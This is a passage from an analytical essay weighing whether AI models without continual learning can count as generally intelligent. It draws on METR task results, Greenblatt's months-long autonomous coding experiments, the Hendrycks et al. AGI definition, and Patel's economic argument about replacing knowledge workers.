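Results on METR's newer tasks support the same distinction. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful evaluation depends partly on knowing what METR's researchers already have and what they lack, which an employee learns over months. But an outsider might also fail, so the models' failure could be due to either missing experience or poor judgment.

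The best evidence on months-long work is Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026). He had models work almost alone on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of labour. He spent an hour or two writing guidance and built software to coordinate the agents. In each project, the models completed what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work. One of the programs matched or came close to beating a large commercial product in some respects, though it had bugs and poor code and lacked some features.

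The models could do this because the work is easy to check. They wrote tests and kept changing the program until it passed, so a bad decision wasted time but seldom ruined the project. The program and its tests also contained most of what a later session needed to know, and Patel concedes that a model can manage without learning in that case. Greenblatt estimated that in March 2026, models had a 50% chance of completing such projects at a length somewhere between one month and several years, and a 90% chance at a length of hours or days.

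The models got much less done on harder work. Greenblatt also had them improve an AI system that was already well optimised, and they made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They mostly made small adjustments instead of finding better ideas. In his attempts to automate safety research, the main obstacle was the models' poor judgment. They made bad choices or thought something was good when it wasn't. He expected 15 minutes of human advice every day or so to help a lot, but found that the models weren't very good at taking advice.

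That last observation is close to Patel's complaint. Greenblatt, however, thinks that models get their judgment in a field mainly from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in that field, and that this judgment is improving more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. If he is right, a better base model would help more than a record of past mistakes. Learning on the job also depends on judgment, because a worker who can't tell good work from bad will learn the wrong lessons from it, as happened to the agents whose notes got worse the more they revised them.

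### General by which standard

Whether premise 2 holds depends on the standard for general intelligence, as the case of H.M. showed. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., October 2025) defines general AI as matching the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. It takes ten abilities from a theory of human intelligence, gives each 10% of the total score, and adapts psychologists' tests of people to score models. One of the ten is storing new information in long-term memory, which is separate from recalling what the model already knows. GPT-5 scored a little under 60% overall and zero for storage.

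On this scale, a frozen model that matched people in everything else would lose the same 10 points as H.M. and score 90%. No progress in reasoning or mathematics could earn it those points, so premise 2 is true by construction.

The scale leaves open how much a missing 10 points should matter, and whether to test the model alone or the whole product. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a very long context window as a way of covering for missing memory, so they don't credit it as storage. But Claude Opus 5.5 could answer most questions about earlier conversations from its notes, and a test scored only on answers would have given it credit. Counting the notes makes sense for measuring what a system can do, but it is reasonable to exclude them when comparing its mind with a person's, as a psychologist would take away a patient's notebook before a memory test.

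Patel prefers to define general AI economically, as AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. No system comes close to that. In a 2026 survey of 1,719 executives by the consultancy McKinsey, which Tech.eu cites, 80% said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's earnings, about the same share as the year before. Patel rejects the explanation that companies are slow to adopt new technology. He argues that they hire strangers all the time, and that a model as capable as a person would be easier to take on because it could read all of a firm's messages in minutes.

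Patel measures the shortfall by revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. In August 2026 Reuters, citing a source, put Anthropic's annual rate of revenue above $65 billion, and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion. Together that is about a third of 1% of $30 trillion in wages. Buyers pay far less for a model's work than for a person's, so models could be doing a larger share of the work. The figures are still compatible with his view that models can't yet replace many workers. They don't show that a lack of continual learning is the reason, and revenue has grown quickly without that ability.

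Under the economic standard, premise 2 is an empirical claim, and a calculation shows why it is plausible. Patel writes that people do a hundred things a day that require judgment and knowledge of their workplace. If a model gets each of them right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets through only 37% of days without a mistake. At 99.9%, it gets through 90%. People gain that last fraction of reliability through experience, as they learn which client hates jokes and which supplier sends its invoices late. But a better model or a better file of notes could improve reliability too. Patel expects that by 2030 AI companies will have made significant progress on continual learning, and that he will still think something else is missing. So he doesn't think continual learning is enough, and his standard can't show by itself that it is the part that matters.

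Sutskever's standard for general AI is the ability to learn any job. Like Hendrycks's, it makes learning part of the definition, so a system that lacks the ability to learn cannot meet it. Frozen models do learn within a session, as in ARC-AGI-3, but in the puzzle tests they mostly failed to turn that experience into skill at new kinds of task.

### A ceiling or a delay

People who accept all this evidence can still disagree about how much the missing ability matters. One view is that it limits how useful a model can be in a long job. Suppose a new employee starts at 60% of a frozen model's daily output and improves by one percentage point a day. She matches the model's daily output after 40 working days and its total output after 80. The model is therefore the better choice for a two-week project, but she is the better choice for a job that lasts years, even if she never has the model's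 general knowledge. A newer model would start higher, but it would know no more about this employer than the last one did, except through its notes.

This view fits the interventions at OpenAI, the models that took advice badly and the flat earnings in McKinsey's survey. It is strongest for jobs where much of the useful knowledge is never written down and nobody can quickly tell whether the work was good. But none of the evidence comes from directly comparing a model with a new employee over several months, so the size of the disadvantage is unknown.

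The other view is that models learn inefficiently but can still reach any level of skill, because developers can compensate with data and computing power. Greenblatt argued this in his reply to Patel. He estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expected the largest training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, more than 3,000 times as many. A model that learned as efficiently as a person from that much computation would be vastly superhuman. Models aren't, so they must be learning much less efficiently. He still expects developers to overcome this by training once and running many copies, and by building many practice tasks. He thinks AI research will probably be fully automated before any AI learns on the job as efficiently as the best people do.

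The progress in mathematics and software supports his view for work that a program can check. It doesn't show that the method extends to work with slow or ambiguous feedback, where extra computing power gives a model less to learn from. This shortage of feedback also makes poor judgment weaker evidence for the sceptics, because a model with a perfect memory system would face it too.

The evidence to the end of 2026 therefore doesn't support premise 2 as a claim about how capable a system can become. Models with fixed weights have passed most of the skill tests that people expected them to fail, and they improved fastest in fields where they learned nothing from users. As a claim about replacing people in long jobs, the premise is plausible but unproven, because poor judgment and unreliability would also explain much of the record. The premise is certain only if "general" is defined to include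 the ability to learn, and then it isn't evidence that models with fixed weights will fail at any particular kind of work.
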